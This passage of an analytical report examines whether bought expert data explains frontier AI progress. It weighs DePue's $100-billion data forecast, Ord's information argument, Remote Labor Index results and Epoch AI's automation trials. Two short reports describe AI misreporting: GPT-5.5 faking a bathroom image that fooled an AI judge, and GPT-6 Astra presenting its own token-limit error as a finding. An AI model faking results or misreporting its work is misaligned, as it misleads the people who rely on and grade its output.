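The companies that buy the most expert data also have the most computing power, so their success alone can't show which matters more. The clearest test would be to train the same model four times, with every combination of the leader's and the follower's data and computing power. The scores here are invented:

| | Follower's data | Leader's data |
|---|---|---|
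| **Follower's computing power** | 50% | 58% |
| **Leader's computing power** | 62% | 75% |

In this example, the leader's data adds 8 points for the follower and 13 for the leader, because a developer with more computing power can learn more from the same tasks. The leader could then justify paying more for data than the follower, so its advantage in computing would lead to an advantage in data.

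A leader is unlikely to lend a rival its data for such a test. A supplier could run part of the test by training two copies of an open model with equal computing power, one on its own tasks and one on tasks taken from GitHub. Surge AI trained Kimi K2.7 Code on its own tasks but did not train a second copy on GitHub tasks.

Outsiders can look for the effect of purchased data by checking which subjects the leading models are ahead in. More computing power in pretraining should help a model in most subjects, while a private set of legal tasks should help mainly with law and closely related work. If a company led only in the fields where it had bought data, and the test questions were new to every model, that would suggest the data was responsible. But the company may also have used more computing power for reinforcement learning in those fields, and outsiders could not rule this out unless it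 disclosed how it divided that computing power. Kourabi and Patel estimated in January 2026 that Alibaba's Qwen team used only about 5 per cent as much computing power for post-training as for pretraining. A developer in that position could fall behind even with excellent tasks, because it would not be training on them enough.

Restrictions on distillation could provide further evidence. If American developers blocked it and Chinese models fell further behind within a few months, with no change in Chinese developers' supply of chips, that would suggest the leaders' data accounts for much of the gap.

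## The forecast of $100 billion a year for data by 2030

DePue expects private data to set the leading models apart and AI developers to spend more than $100 billion a year on data by 2030. *A Stargate for Data* calls for a data-collection effort on the scale of Stargate, the vast programme of data-centre building it is named after.

### The argument

DePue calls the public web a one-time subsidy to AI and expects developers to use up its useful text soon, citing Epoch AI's figure of 300 trillion tokens. Reinforcement learning gave developers a second free source of data, the mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers already online, but the hard problems are running out too.

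The next premise is that today's methods, pretraining and reinforcement learning, could master most paid work with more computing power and small improvements if developers had the data. DePue thinks leading models would "surely" be as good at accounting, legal advice and many medical tasks as they are at software if they had equally good training data in those fields. Physical work would follow about three years later. The essay's precedent is chess, which people once thought would require general intelligence.

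On this view, developers lack a record of how everyone else works. Some of this knowledge is in the files of companies, universities and governments. The rest is only in people's heads, such as how an experienced insurance clerk handles exceptions. Developers will have to license the files and pay people to record what they know.

DePue concludes that spending will pass $100 billion a year and that the speed of automation will depend directly on how fast developers collect data about the economy. One conclusion could be right without the other. Developers might spend the money and find that something else holds automation back, or they might automate a lot of work with much less data.

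### Nearly doubling every year

DePue puts suppliers' revenue at roughly $7 billion a year and considers growth of more than tenfold by 2030 "quite reasonable". But ten times $7 billion is only $70 billion. Reaching $100 billion takes growth of 100 ÷ 7 ≈ 14.3 times, and over four years that means multiplying by

14.3^(1/4) ≈ 1.94

every year. The $7 billion leaves out what developers spend on their own data teams, which the $100 billion may include. If today's true total is $10 billion, tenfold growth is enough and the annual increase falls from 94 to 78 per cent. The starting figure is uncertain in any case, since the largest suppliers' known revenues add up to only about half of $7 billion.

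For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* gives the growth in computing spending at the two largest AI startups.

| | Growth |
|---|---|
| Data spending needed to reach $100 billion | 1.9 times a year |
| Mercor's revenue, 2025 to the first half of 2026 (annualised) | 3.4 times |
| Scale AI's revenue, 2024 to 2025 | less than 1.2 times |
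| New AI computing capacity | 2.5 times a year |
| OpenAI's spending on computing | 3 times a year |
| Anthropic's spending on computing | 4 times a year |

Mercor has grown much faster than the forecast requires, but partly by taking customers from Scale AI. The two companies' combined revenue grew by only about 40 to 56 per cent between 2024 and 2025. That probably understates the market's growth, since Scale's customers also moved to other suppliers. No one has published a reliable series of figures for the whole industry.

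Spending on computing has grown even faster, but it cannot keep growing at that rate until 2030. If Anthropic's quadrupled every year for four more years, it would rise from about $40 billion a year to about $10 trillion. The ratio of data spending to computing spending is a more useful guide. Anthropic and OpenAI together spend about $90 billion a year on computing, and $7 billion of data spending equals about 8 per cent of that. At the same ratio, $100 billion of data spending would correspond to about $1.3 trillion of computing spending. The data forecast is therefore not outlandish if one expects computing spending to reach that level.

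DePue goes further and argues that developers should invest equally in data and computing because the two are equally important. But equally important inputs don't necessarily require equal spending. A car needs both an engine and oil, for example, and the engine costs far more.

The forecast also implies a very large workforce. If two thirds of the $100 billion went to experts, as at Mercor, they would receive about $67 billion. Mercor's 30,000 or so contractors together earn about $1.5 billion a year, so at the same rate that sum would pay for about 1.4 million people. Some of the money would go to the owners of archives instead, but Greenblatt's objection that developers cannot expand the supply of good tasks as easily as the supply of chips is much stronger at this scale.

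### Whether more tasks would help enough

Another objection is that a model learns little from each attempt at a task. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compares pretraining and reinforcement learning by how many bits of information they provide. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

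In pretraining, a model learns from every token. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. Accounting for how common each token is leaves about 11 bits to learn, and also using the preceding text leaves about 3. As a rough check, Ord assumes that GPT-4 has about 10^12 parameters, which can store about 3×10^13 bits, and that it was trained on about 10^13 tokens. That gives 3 bits of storage per token.

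In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail grader, a model may write thousands of tokens before it learns whether it succeeded. That is at most one bit per attempt, and less when the result is predictable. If the model succeeds with probability q, the information in the result is

−q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) bits.

The pass-or-fail result of one attempt at a task provides one bit of information when the success rate is 50 per cent. At 2 per cent, the minimum that several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted, it provides 0.14 bits, so 64 attempts provide about 9 bits in total, as much as three tokens of web text.

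Ord estimates that reasoning models of the period used more than 10,000 tokens per attempt, and that an attempt at a one- to two-hour software task might use a million. At those lengths, a model would get less than one bit of information for every 10,000 to 1,000,000 tokens it wrote, compared with 3 bits per token in pretraining.

These figures look discouraging when applied to DePue's forecast. At $200 to $2,000 a task, $100 billion buys 50 million to 500 million tasks. If a model attempts each task 64 times and learns a full bit every time, it gets 3.2 billion to 32 billion bits, about as much information as in 1 billion to 11 billion tokens of text. DeepSeek-V4's larger model was trained on 33 trillion tokens. Mechanize estimates that the computing needed to use a task costs $2,400, which comes to $120 billion to $1.2 trillion for all the tasks.

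But a bit about whether a repair worked can be far more valuable than a bit about the wording of a hasty forum comment, as Ord acknowledges. If Kimi K2.7 Code had attempted each of its 1,700 tasks from Surge AI 64 times and learned 3 bits from every attempt, it would have received about 330,000 bits, which is as much information as a single novel's worth of pretraining text contains. Yet the tasks raised the model's score on DeepSWE by 12.4 percentage points. The number of bits a model can learn from a set of tasks is therefore a poor guide to how much those tasks will improve the skill they were written for.

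The forecast may be more informative about breadth. Ord's best guess is that reinforcement learning produces great depth in a narrow field, while pretraining also teaches thousands of subjects that the developers never had in mind. Google DeepMind's early game-playing programs were similarly narrow. One was superhuman at Go but couldn't play noughts and crosses, and training a program on one Atari game usually made it harder for that program to learn another.

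If training a language model on one kind of work doesn't improve it at others, developers will have to buy tasks for every kind separately, which supports the spending forecast but makes automation slow and expensive. Surge AI's experiments offer some evidence that skills do transfer, since a model trained only on questions about PDF documents also improved at office work. Such transfer makes each task more valuable, but it also means that developers need fewer tasks to cover the economy.

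Experts can also supply more information per attempt. A grader that gives partial credit provides more than one bit, although Ord doubts that a model could use more than a few. Written answers provide much more, because a model learns from every token when it imitates them. At 3 bits per token, a 1,000-token answer contains about 3,000 bits. A developer short of computing power might therefore want experts to write more answers and fewer tasks, at least in subjects where models can't yet write good answers.

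### Alternatives to buying the data

People learn far more from a given amount of text than models do. DePue concedes that a person may need one textbook where a model needs the equivalent of hundreds, and that someone may find a way to close the gap. But he argues that such discoveries are slow and hard to predict, while the current approach already works. Betting that no such discovery will come within four years is reasonable but not safe. A method that halved the data needed would remove one year's doubling from the forecast.

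Data owners may also refuse to sell. One reader of the essay predicts that most large companies will insist on zero data retention, meaning that the developer stores none of their requests or files. The reader also expects these companies to change supplier if they suspect a developer of getting around it. DePue suggests that developers could use their high valuations to buy datasets or whole companies, run businesses at a loss to collect the data, and persuade important firms to stop deleting old records. Governments could require researchers with public grants to share their data. Buying a company for its records would be very expensive, so refusals could slow automation and still increase spending.

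If AI could learn on the job, as the same reader suggests, it could automate much private work without anyone selling the data. But this would be wasteful, because a thousand insurers would each have to teach their own copy of the model to handle claims, when a developer could buy one good set of tasks and train every copy at once. Learning on the job would suit knowledge specific to one firm much better than knowledge shared by a whole profession.

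Models were not yet good at learning from experience in mid-2026. Epoch AI tested whether they could get better at a complicated board game by playing it, and the results suggested that they struggled to do so. Better memory or a new training method could change that quickly.

Models can also write their own tasks, but so far this works best when a program can check the answers. Another reader of DePue's essay proposes simulating physical and biological systems, so that a model learns from new results instead of another model's text. The reader adds that simulating a living cell accurately requires understanding it first, and that the data for this is sparse. Simulation will probably help more with engineering, where the physics is well known.

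### The Remote Labor Index

The claim that a lack of data holds automation back is easier to test than the spending forecast. Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety built the Remote Labor Index from freelance projects that clients had paid for, including architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and was worth $200, according to Scale AI. Human judges compare a model's work with the professional's, and the model's score is the share of projects in which its work is at least as good.

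The best agent scored 2.5 per cent in October 2025 (Jones, *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*, 2025). Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent by July 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent that November (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026), more than sixteen times the best score about a year earlier.

If missing data was the obstacle, developers must have either found a lot of it that year or learned to do more with what they had, and the score alone doesn't show which. A small improvement in quality can also make many projects pass at once, so a sixteenfold rise in the score doesn't imply sixteen times as much data.

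Some of the gain came from a better setup for the models, which required no new training data. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that in the July tests each model had up to 24 hours and a computer with more than 30 professional applications. A second agent criticised the work as a demanding client would, and the model then revised it.

Models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. They failed at some jobs that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music or trying out a real-time video game, but could finish some coding and digital art in minutes when a person would need hours. DePue could reasonably attribute this unevenness to gaps in the data. However, the Center for AI Safety identifies operating professional software as one of the agents' weakest skills. Many occupations need that skill, so one set of training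 environments might fix failures in architecture, video and music together, at much lower cost than collecting data for each field.

The tests also show why developers will still need people to grade such work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its scores for earlier models matched those of human graders. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9 per cent, while people had given it 6.3 per cent. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom, while its 3D model was malformed. To catch this, a grader has to open the file in the right program and inspect it, which the AI judge could not do reliably. A developer that used this judge in reinforcement learning would risk training models to fake their results.

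Price is another obstacle that more data may not remove. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project. If it had spent the full budget every time, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, nearly five times the median project's value, not counting the cost of paying someone to pick out the acceptable ones. At a success rate of 41.3 per cent, the same budget would mean about $360 per acceptable result. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, note that many tasks are already not worth the price of Fable 5.2. More training data could raise the success rate, but people will keep doing jobs that aren't worth the cost of computing, even if a model can do them.

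### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI ran a narrower and stricter trial in October 2026. It gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and graded the results by the standard it applies to employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the criteria on average. They regard that as failure because someone would still have to find and fix the mistakes in every task.

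Newer models did better, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

One of the October failures is hard to blame on missing information. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and allowed them too few tokens, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about those models. It presumably had information about what a token limit does, but it didn't check whether its own mistake had caused the result.

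In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart, while a designer made a simple one. The examples were all finished charts, with no record of what the designers had tried and removed. DePue thinks developers lack that kind of record, so this failure fits the essay's argument better than the token limit does.

Epoch AI could distinguish between these explanations by giving a model Epoch AI's old drafts and editors' comments to use while it works. If the score rises to the employee standard, the model had lacked information about this particular workplace. If it doesn't, Epoch AI could train the model on similar tasks from other organisations and test it again. Improvement then would show that the model had lacked practice, which developers can provide by buying data. If neither step helped, the method would more likely be at fault,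 and spending $100 billion on data would be a poor way to fix it.

The trial also shows how automation can arrive suddenly. Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch AI now partly automates that work. A company may save little by using a model that meets 90 per cent of the criteria, but it can hand over the whole task once the model meets them all. This supports DePue's view that the last pieces of data can be the most valuable, provided that data is what raises the model from 90 to 100 per cent.

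### What to look for by 2028

If data spending grows at a constant rate from $7 billion in 2026 to $100 billion in 2030, it will reach about $14 billion in 2027 and $26 billion in 2028. If it is only $15 billion in 2028, it will have to grow about 2.6-fold in each of the next two years to meet the forecast, which is faster than the forecast requires now. Measures of this spending should include in-house teams and licences but exclude what suppliers earn from banks and other companies that don't develop models. Mercor expects most of its revenue to come from such customers by 2030, so its revenue could rise sharply while developers' spending on data levels off.

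The ratio of spending on data to spending on computing will show whether developers agree with DePue about how important data is. If it rises well above 8 per cent, they are finding data more useful or harder to get. If spending on computing keeps growing faster than spending on data, they are evidently getting more from each dataset or finding substitutes.

Accounting would be a good test of the claim about automation. A developer or supplier could train two copies of the same model with equal computing power, only one of them on a large new set of private accounting tasks, and compare both on work from firms that contributed nothing to the training. A large gain from the new tasks would support DePue's prediction that enough data would make the model as good at accounting as it is at software. A small gain from a broad, well-made set would be hard to reconcile with the essay, and so would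 a sharp rise in accounting scores from one model generation to the next without new accounting data.
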